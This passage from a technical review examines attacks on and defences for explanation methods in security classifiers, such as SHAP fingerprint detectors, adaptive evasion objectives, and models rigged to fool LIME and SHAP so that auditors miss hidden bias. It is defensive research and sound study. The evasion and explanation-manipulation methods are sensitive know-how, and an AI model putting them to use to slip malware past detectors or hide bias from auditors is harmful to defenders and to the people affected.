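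So the robustness comes from the adversarial term, and the greyscale guidance adds none. The version without guidance still includes the heat-map comparison and the blended images, so the ablation can't show whether those contribute anything. Chen and colleagues accept that training without the guidance term may be reasonable when nobody needs the explanations, but they defend it for its effect on explanation quality.

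Better guidance did help with another problem, recognising objects in photographs from an unfamiliar source. For networks trained on one VLCS source and tested on another, replacing the greyscale map with human-made maps raised clean accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8%. Adding heavy noise to the greyscale map instead lowered accuracy to 41.0%. The quality of $M(x)$ therefore matters, but these tests did not include an attack.

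### Using LIME to find spurious features

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, look for features the network should not use, rather than specifying the ones it should. They call a feature spurious if it fails any of three tests:

- LIME gives it a large attribution, but a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, does not treat it as relevant.
- The gradient of the output with respect to it is large, again without support from the reference network.
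- Its LIME attribution varies a lot between slightly altered copies of the input.

They then set the spurious features to zero in the training inputs, penalise the squared gradients with respect to those features, and add FGSM samples to the training data. After retraining, they run LIME again and repeat the cycle until the results stop changing.

Wang and colleagues support this with a Lipschitz argument, meaning one based on a limit to how fast the model's output can change. Their lower bound on the smallest alteration that changes the prediction is

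$$\Delta_{\min}(x)\;\ge\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\big\|\nabla_x f_y(x)\odot(1-m)\big\|_q}.$$

The numerator is the lead of the correct class $y$ over a rival $j$. The denominator is the size of the gradient over the features that are not spurious, since $m$ is 1 for the spurious ones. Counting fewer features shrinks the denominator and increases the guaranteed resistance.

The argument has a gap because the formula treats the gradients on spurious features as zero, while training only makes them small, and an attacker can still exploit them. Suppose a small photograph has 1,000 spurious pixel values, each with a remaining gradient of 0.01, and the gradients on the other values add up to 5. Against an attacker who can shift every value slightly, the denominator should be 15, but the formula uses 5, so it overstates robustness by a factor of three. Goodfellow and colleagues used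 the same accumulation of tiny effects to explain FGSM. The derivation also treats the network as linear near the input, so it gives an approximation and not a guarantee.

The experiments compare a small network, ResNet-18, before and after refinement. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Data and attack | Baseline accuracy | Refined accuracy | Gain in points |
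|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% | 27.4 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM at 0.01 | 30.4% | 43.6% | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% | 18.9 |

The refined network trained on FGSM samples and the baseline apparently didn't, so FGSM training alone could explain gains of this size. Wang and colleagues mention ablation studies but give no figures for them, and they don't compare with plain adversarial training.

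Their results on corrupted photographs are also odd. With noise, blur or fog added, the refined network classified 87.2% of images correctly under FGSM at 0.01, compared with 72.6% on uncorrupted CIFAR-10. Corruption should make images harder to classify, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

### Malware has no greyscale copy

These papers report no tests of either method on security data, and much of the methods' design depends on images. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional network, and a vector of permissions and system calls can't be converted to greyscale.

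Wang and colleagues' reference network is also a problem. A developer could use another malware detector as the reference, but Rosenberg and colleagues' results suggest that the two would rely on similar features, so the penalty may not correct the detector's weak point.

Developers also can't simply ask experts for the right explanation. Bhusal and colleagues showed attributions for a suspicious sequence of log events to a security expert with over ten years of experience. About half of the methods gave high importance to an event that the expert thought shouldn't rank near the top. Another expert, looking at attributions for PDF malware, would trust only methods that ranked the positions of images highest. But SHAP also picked out a feature of the author field that intrigued this expert, who had never considered it a sign of malware. If experts can learn from a model's explanation, forcing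 the model to match their prior beliefs could discard useful evidence.

Attackers can also add features that a sample doesn't yet contain. LIME doesn't test such additions, so refinement based on it would never flag h1 in the toy detector's malware. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that LIME ranked a perturbed feature first in only 6.4% of cases on network data, which should be easier for it because most features always have a value. Changing LIME's sampling to follow network protocol rules raised this to 15.2%.

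It may be better to base $M(x)$ on the attacker's abilities than on an expert's opinion of each feature. On Android, the desired explanation could be that no feature an attacker can freely add lowers the malware score. Enforcing this completely produces a monotonic detector, with the loss of accuracy described earlier, but a penalty would let the developer enforce it partially.

Discrete features cause a subtler problem. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but an attacker changes a feature from 0 to 1. Suppose the toy detector replaces h1's contribution of $-3h_1$ with

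$$-3\,(3h_1^2-2h_1^3).$$

The slope of this curve is $-18h_1(1-h_1)$, which is zero at both $h_1 = 0$ and $h_1 = 1$. Every real app has one of these two values, so a gradient penalty on $h_1$ would be zero for every app, even though adding $h_1$ lowers the malware's score by 3.

### Changing the explanation but not the model

The curved detector is a small example of an objection from Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*. They point out that guiding a model with desired explanations resembles the way attackers train a model to give false ones. A developer who penalises attention to the background may therefore get a model that ignores it, or one that still uses it but no longer shows this in its explanations. They raise this as an open question and don't demonstrate it on a particular method.

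If h1 helps to classify the training apps, a detector that uses h1 without this showing in the gradient has a lower total loss than one that stops using it. Both have a penalty of zero, but the first makes fewer mistakes. Nothing in the loss favours the detector that stops using h1 unless the training also includes malware with h1 added.

Heo and colleagues prove a related result for a class of smooth random functions. Setting the slope to zero at every training point doesn't stop the output from changing elsewhere, unless the functions are very smooth overall. Chen and colleagues' own theory has the same condition. They bound the change in prediction, when the background changes by $\Delta$, by

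$$\big\|\nabla_{\mathrm{bg}}f(x)\big\|\,\|\Delta\|+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient itself can change. For the curved detector the first part is zero, but $\kappa$ is 18, so the bound allows a change of 9 when the attacker adds h1. The bound also treats the explanation as the gradient, whereas EGAT penalises Grad-CAM maps.

Something close to this happened in Heo and colleagues' experiment with the digits. The typical gradient on the misleading half of the image was 0.0023 in the network trained with the gradient penalty and 6.7, nearly 3,000 times as large, in one trained on a certified form of the pixel alterations. The penalty had shrunk the network's gradients everywhere, so this difference doesn't show that the network had stopped using the misleading patch. Relative to the gradient on the digit itself, the gradient on the misleading half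 was larger in the penalised network (0.26) than in the other (0.05). The penalised network's average accuracy with misleading patches was 72.5%, compared with 96.9% when Heo and colleagues combined the penalty with PGD.

Researchers can tell a faithful explanation from a manipulated one by changing the penalised feature and measuring the prediction. For malware, this usually means adding the feature rather than removing it.

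| Toy detector | Gradient for h1 in real apps | Malware's score | Score after adding h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Dependence hidden | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Dependence removed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Real features come in groups. If training penalises attribution to a permission, the model may switch to the system call that goes with it. Changing only the permission would then wrongly suggest that the penalty had worked, so the test should also change the features that normally accompany it. An evasion attack restricted to the penalised features and those that accompany them would make these changes automatically, and the developer could compare its success against models trained with and without the penalty.

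Chen and colleagues use two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the regions that the explanation ranks highest, so higher is better. It can be high even if the model also relies on something the explanation omits. Sufficiency is the fall when only the highest-ranked regions remain, so lower is better. Sufficiency is more informative here because if a model relies on the background and the explanation doesn't show it, the probability should fall when the background is removed.

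In EGAT's ablation, adding the guidance term improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight image sets and sufficiency on only two. Average sufficiency worsened from 28.2 to 34.3 points. These results are what one would expect if the guidance had produced explanations that misrepresent how the network makes decisions. They don't prove it, because cutting images into pieces also confuses networks for other reasons, but they weaken the case for keeping the term to improve explanations.

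### Faithfulness before anyone attacks

A penalty can only work as intended if the attribution method is reasonably faithful. In an early systematic comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) tested six methods on four neural networks. They set the $k$ highest-ranked features to zero, or to a neutral equivalent, and recorded the score of the originally predicted class. The faster the score falls as $k$ grows, the better the explanation. The table gives the area under the curve of score against $k$ for four of the methods, so lower is better.

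| Method | Android, Drebin features | PDF malware | Android, raw bytecode | Flaws in source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

Integrated Gradients performed best overall, and SHAP performed badly. For some benign Android apps, SHAP returned only zeros. The methods often differed on the ten most important features, and on source code each method produced a different list. The explanations still helped find mistakes in the data. In all four datasets, Warnecke and colleagues found features unrelated to security that strongly influenced the predictions.

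The ranking partly reflects the test. Integrated Gradients usually measures contributions relative to an input of zeros, and the test sets features to zero, so the two measure nearly the same thing. LIME also used only 500 altered copies of each sample, which is very few for the thousands of Drebin features.

Bhusal and colleagues later similarly concluded that methods using the network's internals identify relevant features better than LIME and SHAP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues got conflicting results on network traffic when they replaced top-ranked features with their means and correlated the attributions with the changes in prediction. Averaged over four datasets, SHAP scored highest for a neural network, at 0.63, followed by Integrated Gradients at 0.57, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) at 0.51, and LIME at 0.28.

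These studies differ in their data, models and settings, and in what they mean by faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts the existing measures by which inputs they compare, how they score each comparison and how they combine the scores. One measure in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), for instance, replaces random groups of features rather than the top-ranked ones. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another without contradiction.

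Single figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *PROVEX* (2025) explains an intrusion detector that works on graphs of system activity, and reports a comprehensiveness of 0.82 and a sufficiency of 0.15. Both look good, but they would be easier to interpret alongside the figures for an equal number of randomly chosen connections in the graph.

A deeper problem, identified by El-Mahmoud and colleagues, is that explanation methods often query the model about traffic that can't exist. LIME may create a non-TCP flow with TCP flags, or one whose mean packet length exceeds its maximum. The model's outputs for these flows affect the explanation but don't show how it handles real traffic. When the researchers made LIME's samples follow protocol rules, its faithfulness score changed sign in five of twelve comparisons, including all four for neural networks. LIME's average for the neural networks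 fell from 0.28 to −0.07, and DeepLIFT overtook Integrated Gradients.

The new samples also showed that LIME was less consistent than it had seemed. In six settings, ordinary LIME returned the same top features on every run. With rule-abiding samples, the average overlap between runs was only 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and the repair of invalid flows together, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Their faithfulness test also has a weakness, because it replaces a yes/no feature with its mean, a value that no real flow has.

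Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid artificial inputs altogether. They take the features that an explanation ranks highest, find real samples with similar values for those features, and check whether the model's predictions for those samples match the prediction being explained. In ten tests on credit and crime data with models built to mislead LIME or SHAP, the correct explanation always scored better on this check. Two standard measures that alter the inputs failed in half of their tests.

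But for a security classifier, the check has two weaknesses. If a permission and a system call always occur together, both predict the model's output equally well, even if the model uses only one of them. The check also stays close to real samples, so it misses the inputs that attackers create, which still run but are often unlike anything in the training data. The protocol rules are a better boundary because they exclude impossible traffic without excluding unusual traffic. They still don't guarantee that someone could produce traffic that follows them, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave reconstructing real flows as a separate, stricter test.

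## SHAP values as input to a second detector

A developer can leave the classifier unchanged and train a second model to recognise altered samples by their unusual SHAP values, even if their features look ordinary.

Researchers first tried this on images. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, computed SHAP values for the neurons in a late layer of an image classifier and trained a second network on the values from clean and altered images. This detector reached an AUC of about 0.97, meaning that it would score a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one about 97% of the time. The AUC was about the same for types of attack left out of the training data. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar detector that also learns from clean and altered images, so a developer has to generate attacks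 to train either one.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement and applied the idea to the Internet of Things (IoT), connected devices such as sensors and smart appliances. Using part of CICIoT2023, a collection of traffic from 105 devices, they trained a neural network to label flows as benign or malicious from 39 features.

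They then explained the network's predictions with DeepExplainer, a version of SHAP for neural networks, using a sample of clean training flows as the background. The 39 SHAP values of a flow are its fingerprint. The second model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the input from them. It trains only on clean fingerprints, so it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. For a fingerprint $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$, the error is

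$$s=\|z-\hat z\|_2^2 .$$

The detector flags a flow as altered if $s$ is above 0.02, a threshold based on the 99th percentile of the errors on clean validation flows.

Sharma and colleagues compared this detector with what they call an adversarially trained model, using 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 altered flows per attack.

| | SHAP fingerprints | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean flows wrongly flagged | 0.45% | 2.65% |
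| FGSM flows flagged | 99.48% | 89.77% |
| PGD flows flagged | 100% | 92.10% |
| DeepFool flows flagged | 99.04% | 66.49% |

The "adversarial accuracy" of 0.9948 that they report under FGSM is the share of altered flows that the detector caught. Accuracy over clean and altered flows together was 0.9952. The F1 score was 0.998 under PGD and 0.993 under DeepFool.

None of the test attacks appeared in the autoencoder's training data, so it can't have memorised them. The comparison model was trained on FGSM samples and still missed more flows than the autoencoder did for all three attacks, including FGSM.

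### What the scores leave out

The comparison model isn't adversarially trained in the usual sense, because both models sort flows into clean and altered rather than benign and malicious. The paper also contradicts itself about how the comparison model was trained. It says the model was trained on FGSM samples, but also that both models are autoencoders trained only on clean data.

An attack gets through if the classifier labels it benign and the second detector doesn't flag it. Sharma and colleagues don't report how often their attacks fooled the classifier, so we can't tell from the scores how many got past both models. If the classifier still labels an altered flow malicious, the attack has failed whether or not the detector flags it.

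A more serious problem is that the fingerprints come only from malicious flows. SHAP values add up to the score minus the base value, so the prediction can be worked out from a fingerprint. In the first section's toy detector, the base value is −3.6, so an app is labelled malware exactly when its SHAP values sum to at least 3.6. The unaltered malware has a sum of 5.6, and adding h1 lowers it to 2.6. A rule that flags every sum below 3.6 would catch all successful evasions without flagging any malware that the classifier already detects, but it would also flag every app that the classifier correctly labels benign.

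A detector trained on malicious fingerprints could be doing much the same thing. It would look excellent in a test that contains only malicious flows, but in a working network nobody knows in advance which flows are malicious. The classifier labels a successful evasion benign, so to catch one, the second detector must also check flows with that label and accept the fingerprints of those that really are benign.

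The false positive rate of 0.0045 measures false alarms on ordinary traffic only if the 10,000 clean test flows include benign ones, which the paper doesn't state. If they do, the result is much more impressive, but a monitor that handled 10,000 benign flows per second would still raise 45 false alarms every second.

Two simple controls would help here: a detector that uses only the classifier's output, and the same autoencoder trained on the original 39 features. If either did as well, the fingerprints would be unnecessary.

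Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the fingerprints doesn't settle this. They report that the time between packets rose from 33rd to 2nd in importance under FGSM, but one set of their figures is probably a copying error. The figures for FGSM and DeepFool are identical for all 39 features, even though the detector missed 52 flows from one attack and 96 from the other.

### Realistic traffic and the cost of SHAP

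All three attacks edited feature vectors, and Sharma and colleagues do not report the size of the changes or any check that real traffic could produce them. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that such unconstrained attacks can produce records that no real flow could generate.

Impossible flows are probably easier for the detector to catch. Under PGD, the feature for IRC, an old chat protocol, rose from 38th to 20th in importance. This suggests that PGD was adding traces of a protocol that the flows didn't use. A realistic attack would avoid such obvious changes.

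El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much attacks on another intrusion detector depended on breaking protocol rules. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM fooled their neural network on 63.7% of the flows that it had classified correctly, and PGD on 74.6%. When they repaired the altered flows to follow the rules, the success rates fell by about a fifth, to 51.5% and 58.8%. An attack that followed the rules from the start would probably do better than one repaired afterwards.

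A flow that follows the rules isn't necessarily realisable, but more realistic attacks are available for testing. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes one by Tan and colleagues that modifies packets as the attacker sends them. It evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues say their method is fast enough for devices with limited resources, but they give no timings. DeepExplainer needs more computation as the number of background flows grows, so any estimate of its speed depends heavily on the settings. El-Mahmoud and colleagues measured 65.1 milliseconds per explanation for SHAP on a neural network, but only 0.01 milliseconds for DeepLIFT, the method on which DeepExplainer builds. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) allows 0.1 milliseconds per flow for the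 whole analysis, or 10,000 flows per second on one processor core. The SHAP time is about 650 times that limit, and the DeepLIFT time is a tenth of it.

In *XAI-SDN* (2026), a random forest classified a flow in 0.0015 milliseconds, and SHAP took 0.5 milliseconds to explain the result, over 300 times as long. Adding SHAP cut the complete system's capacity from 60,606 to 1,953 flows per second. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) recommends reporting the ratio of explanation time to prediction time alongside the absolute figures.

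XAI-SDN explains only the flows that it labels as attacks, which saves time when most traffic is harmless. A fingerprint detector can't skip the flows that the classifier labels benign, because the flows it needs to catch are among them.

### An attacker who knows about the second detector

The attacker in Sharma and colleagues' tests knows everything about the classifier but takes no account of the SHAP stage. An adaptive attacker would have to fool the classifier and keep the attribution looking normal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, write this double aim for images as

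$$\min_x\;\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f(x),c_t\big)+\lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(g(x;f),m_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Delta(x,x_\circ)\le\varepsilon .$$

The first term is small when the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen class $c_t$. The second is small when the explanation $g(x;f)$ resembles the attacker's chosen attribution $m_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The constraint limits how far the altered image $x$ can be from the original $x_\circ$.

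Evading the fingerprint detector is less demanding, because the attacker doesn't need any particular attribution. Any fingerprint with an error below the threshold $\tau$ will do:

$$\min_{x'\in\mathcal F(x)}\;\ell\big(f(x'),\text{benign}\big)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;s(x')-\tau\big).$$

Here $\mathcal F(x)$ contains the flows that the attacker can send and that still do harm. The second term becomes zero once the flow gets past the detector.

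*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that an attack is harder when it must defeat two systems at once, and reports that existing attacks failed to defeat both. But those attacks were not designed to control attributions.

The two aims conflict to some extent. Changing the prediction changes the sum of the SHAP values, so an attacker can't keep the fingerprint of the original malicious flow. The attacker can instead imitate the fingerprint of a benign flow, which a usable detector has to accept. In the toy example, malware with h1 added has the same features as the legitimate messaging app that has h1 and all three suspicious features. Their SHAP values are therefore identical, and a second detector must flag both or neither.

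Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks for future work, partly because they considered SHAP non-differentiable, which would deprive an attacker of useful gradients. This gives a detector built on DeepExplainer little protection, since Zhang and colleagues say their attack extends to DeepLIFT. Their attack faced a related difficulty, because in many neural networks a tiny change to the input leaves the gradient unchanged and so gives no indication of how to alter a gradient-based explanation. They solved this by computing the attack with a smooth approximation of the network's activation function.

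*PASA* (Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence on how much an adaptive attack would matter. Its detector adds random noise to a sample and measures how much the classifier's outputs and Integrated Gradients attributions change. As in the fingerprint method, the thresholds are set using only clean samples. On the network flows of CIC-IDS2017, PASA reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 against five attacks that were not designed to evade it, though Bhusal and colleagues warn that the altered flows may be impossible to produce in real traffic.

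The adaptive attacks were tested only on CIFAR-10 photographs. Against ordinary PGD, the detector's AUC was 0.98. It fell to 0.75 when the attack also tried to preserve the original image's attributions, and to 0.69 when the attack tried to preserve the classifier's raw outputs as well. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Every altered image still fooled the classifier.

Bhusal and colleagues stress that the full attack took 28 seconds per image, compared with 0.065 seconds for PGD. That would slow down an attacker who needed millions of samples but would hardly deter one who needed a single sample. The attack was designed to match the original attributions, whereas PASA measures how attributions change under noise, so an attack aimed directly at the detector might lower the AUC further.

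Other detectors have done worse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten of them and concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to altered samples were not. AmI, a defence for face recognition, strengthens the neurons that an interpretability method marks as important and rejects an image if this changes the prediction. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) reduced AmI's detection rate to 0% with attacks that didn't take the defence into account. Attackers can also get past SentiNet, an image defence that relies on heat maps.

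*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) replies that AmI, with different settings, still works against Carlini's attack. But an attacker who knew the new settings could adapt to them, so this result doesn't establish that AmI is robust.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to distrust very high detection rates. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly classifies every version of a sample within distance $\varepsilon$. It can then be used to build a very slow classifier that withstands changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ without rejecting anything. When the detector rejects an altered input, the classifier searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. Such an input always exists, because the detector accepts the original sample,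 which is within that distance. Any input the search finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, so its label is correct.

Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Sharma and colleagues don't give $\varepsilon$, so their results can't be checked the same way. But if 99% detection held against every attack within a reasonable budget, it would imply that a method that never trains on an attack can produce a remarkably robust classifier.

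### The experiment that would settle it

The deciding experiment would run the joint attack on realistic traffic and count the malicious flows that get past both models. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not test attacks on explanations, so their protocol rules would be only a starting point. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) has a suitable threat model, in which the attacker can change 42 flow features, such as the size and timing of the packets the attacker sends, but not the victim's replies. The researchers should test one attack that uses knowledge of the SHAP background set, the autoencoder and the threshold, and another that uses only queries. They should then replay the successful flows as real traffic to check that they still do harm.

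The autoencoder would need to train on fingerprints of both benign and malicious traffic, and the test would need plenty of benign flows. The researchers could then compare the fingerprint method with a classifier that has had proper adversarial training and with the two simpler detectors, one using only the classifier's output and the other using the original features, all at the same system-wide false alarm rate. Each should face an attack designed for it, with the same budget. The results would support the fingerprint method if it let the fewest attacks through at several budgets. If it only matched the autoencoder on the original features, SHAP would add delay but no protection.

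## How explanations are manipulated through the input or the model

An attacker has to control both the classifier's label and its explanation at once to get past a SHAP fingerprint detector. Other explanation-aware attacks target people. An analyst reviewing a suspicious app may look at only the ten features with the largest attributions, so an attacker who can choose those features can influence the analyst's conclusion.

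### What attackers alter, and what they want to change

Noppel and Wressnegger sort these attacks first by whether the attacker alters the input, the model, or the system. Altering the input means changing the file or the traffic, and altering the model means changing its weights or replacing it. An attacker who alters the system can change any of the software around the model, including the code that computes explanations. Such an attacker could keep the original model for predictions but compute every explanation from a different, innocent-looking model. No accuracy test would reveal this, because the predictions would not change. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, adds the training data as a fourth target.

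The attacks also differ in their aim. The attacker can try to change or preserve the prediction, or ignore it, and has the same three options for the explanation. Only five of the nine combinations are attacks, because in the other four the attacker doesn't try to change anything.

| Prediction | Explanation | What an analyst would see |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Ignored | No alert for the malware. If someone reviews the file anyway, the explanation may expose the alteration. |
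| Changed | Preserved | No alert. A review shows the same evidence as for the unaltered file, with no sign of what changed the label. |
| Preserved | Changed | An alert that points to the wrong features. The analyst may dismiss it as a false alarm or investigate the wrong threat. |
| Changed | Changed | No alert. A review shows harmless features that seem to justify the benign label. |
| Ignored | Changed | A misleading explanation, with or without an alert. |

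The third combination is easy to overlook because neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy measures it. The classifier still detects the malware, and the harm occurs only when a person acts on the explanation.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker who gets malware labeled as benign gains nothing if the explanation still lists malware features. For malware, they consider it more practical to change both the label and the explanation, so that the explanation fits the false label.

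### Why an explanation can move while the prediction stays

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that the classifier's output stayed nearly the same but the explanation matched one they had chosen. Their altered image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ minimises

$$\big\|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-h^t\big\|^2+\gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}})-g(x)\big\|^2 .$$

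The first part is small when the explanation $h$ is close to the target explanation $h^t$. The second is small when the network's output $g$ is close to its output for the original image $x$. The balance between the two parts is set by $\gamma$. Zhang and colleagues' attack in the previous section also has two parts, but it pushes the prediction towards a new class.

One study altered images to manipulate six explanation methods, including the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, using 100 randomly selected images for each method. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. In one example, an altered picture of a dog received the explanation of a picture of a cat.

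Dombrowski and colleagues trace this weakness to curvature. Inputs with the same score form a surface, much as points at the same height on a hill form a contour line. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so where the surface bends, an attacker can move along it and change the gradient's direction without changing the score.

Suppose a model has two features and its lines of equal score are circles. At the starting point, the gradient lies entirely along the first feature. Moving a distance of 0.1 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by only about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same move turns it by about 57 degrees, and the second feature's component of the gradient becomes larger than the first's (0.84 against 0.54, for a gradient of length 1).

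For a gradient scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change between two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same score is at most

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\;\le\;\beta C\,d_g(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $d_g$ is the distance between the inputs measured along the surface. That distance can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ measures how sharply its activation function bends. ReLU, the usual activation function, has a kink, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$. The bound is therefore infinite for ReLU networks and gives them no protection.

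The bound suggests a simple defence of computing the explanation from a copy of the network with a smoother activation function. With $\beta$ around 1, this recovered the original explanations for all the methods tested. It also made explanations considerably harder to manipulate when an attacker targeted the smoothed method directly. However, the explanation is somewhat less faithful, because it describes the smoothed copy and not the network that makes the decision.

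An attacker doesn't necessarily need to know a model's weights to manipulate its explanations. In *eXIAA*, Pesce and Wei (2025) used only a model's predictions and explanations to drastically change its explanations for photographs in a single step, without changing the predicted class. This adds to the case for limiting who can see a detector's explanations.

An attacker has less freedom with malware than with photographs. Drebin's features are 0 or 1, so the attacker can't take small steps along a surface of constant output. In a linear detector these surfaces are also flat, so the plain gradient is the same for every input and changing the input can't change it.

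Gradient times input changes when an attacker adds features, but in a linear model the attributions of the existing features stay the same. If the attacker adds h2, h3 and h4 to the toy malware, its score falls from 2 to 1, and it is still classified as malware. The explanation gains three small negative entries, while s1, s2 and s3 keep their values of 2, 1 and 1. To push s1 out of a top-ten list, the attacker would need to add ten features with absolute weights above 2 that offset each other enough to preserve the label. The attacker has more options with a neural network, because adding one feature can change the attributions of others.

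### Models that recognise an explainer's samples

LIME and the general form of SHAP explain a model by querying it with artificial samples. Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this, because artificial samples often look different from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), the finished model has the form

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

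The model $f$ decides every real case, while a harmless model $\psi$ answers the explainer's queries. The explanation therefore mostly describes $\psi$.

Slack and colleagues tested this on three public datasets: COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants), Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities), and German Credit (1,000 loan applicants). Their $f$ used only race on the first two and only gender on the third, while $\psi$ used one or two unrelated features as decoys.

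When the attack used one decoy feature, LIME ranked it first for every test case in COMPAS and in Communities and Crime, and for 91% of those in German Credit. The attack was somewhat less effective against SHAP. With one decoy, it removed the sensitive feature from first place in 84% of cases on COMPAS, 85% on German Credit and 100% on Communities and Crime. With two decoys, it did so in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the fixed sum of the SHAP values, which tends to spread the attribution over several features.

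The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as $f$ in every test case, but those built to fool SHAP agreed with $f$ in only 91% of cases on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime. When a model misclassifies a real person as an artificial sample, it gives the harmless answer, so the hidden bias doesn't always take effect.

Slack and colleagues didn't test security classifiers, but a supplier could use the same trick to hide that its detector relies on an accidental pattern in the training data. This may be especially easy with network traffic, because LIME creates impossible flows that a model built to deceive could immediately detect. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' protocol rules would remove the most obvious signs that a sample is artificial, and Rawal and colleagues' check would remove all of them because it uses only real samples.

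Gradient methods have a similar weakness, even though they don't query artificial samples. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) start from the idea that real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. They use a theorem that a function defined on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with freely chosen slopes in the directions that lead off the surface. Two models can therefore agree on all real data and have very different gradients, much like the original toy detector and its curved version.

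### SHLIME multiplies the two explanations

Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried to defend against this attack by combining LIME and SHAP. The two methods fail differently as the attacker's model gets better at detecting artificial samples. In Slack and colleagues' experiments on COMPAS, SHAP began to fail at a detection F1 score of about 0.45, then worsened gradually. LIME held up to higher scores but then failed abruptly, becoming very vulnerable above 0.8.

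SHLIME multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. On COMPAS, its accuracy at exposing the bias stayed above 0.8 until the recognition score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. Chauhan and colleagues found that LIME alone also started to fail at about 0.75, so SHLIME improves on LIME mainly by declining more slowly.

SHLIME multiplies a feature's LIME and SHAP values, which isn't a very good way to combine them. If an attack reduces the LIME value to zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value is. In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, an attack changed the LIME value for race from −0.42 to 0.0. Multiplying also loses the direction of the evidence, because two negative values give a positive product. An analyst using SHLIME on malware could not tell whether a feature with a positive score made the app look malicious or benign.

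Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only against attacks designed for LIME or for SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair comparison needs an attack designed for SHLIME itself, which they leave for future work.

### An Android detector with planted explanations

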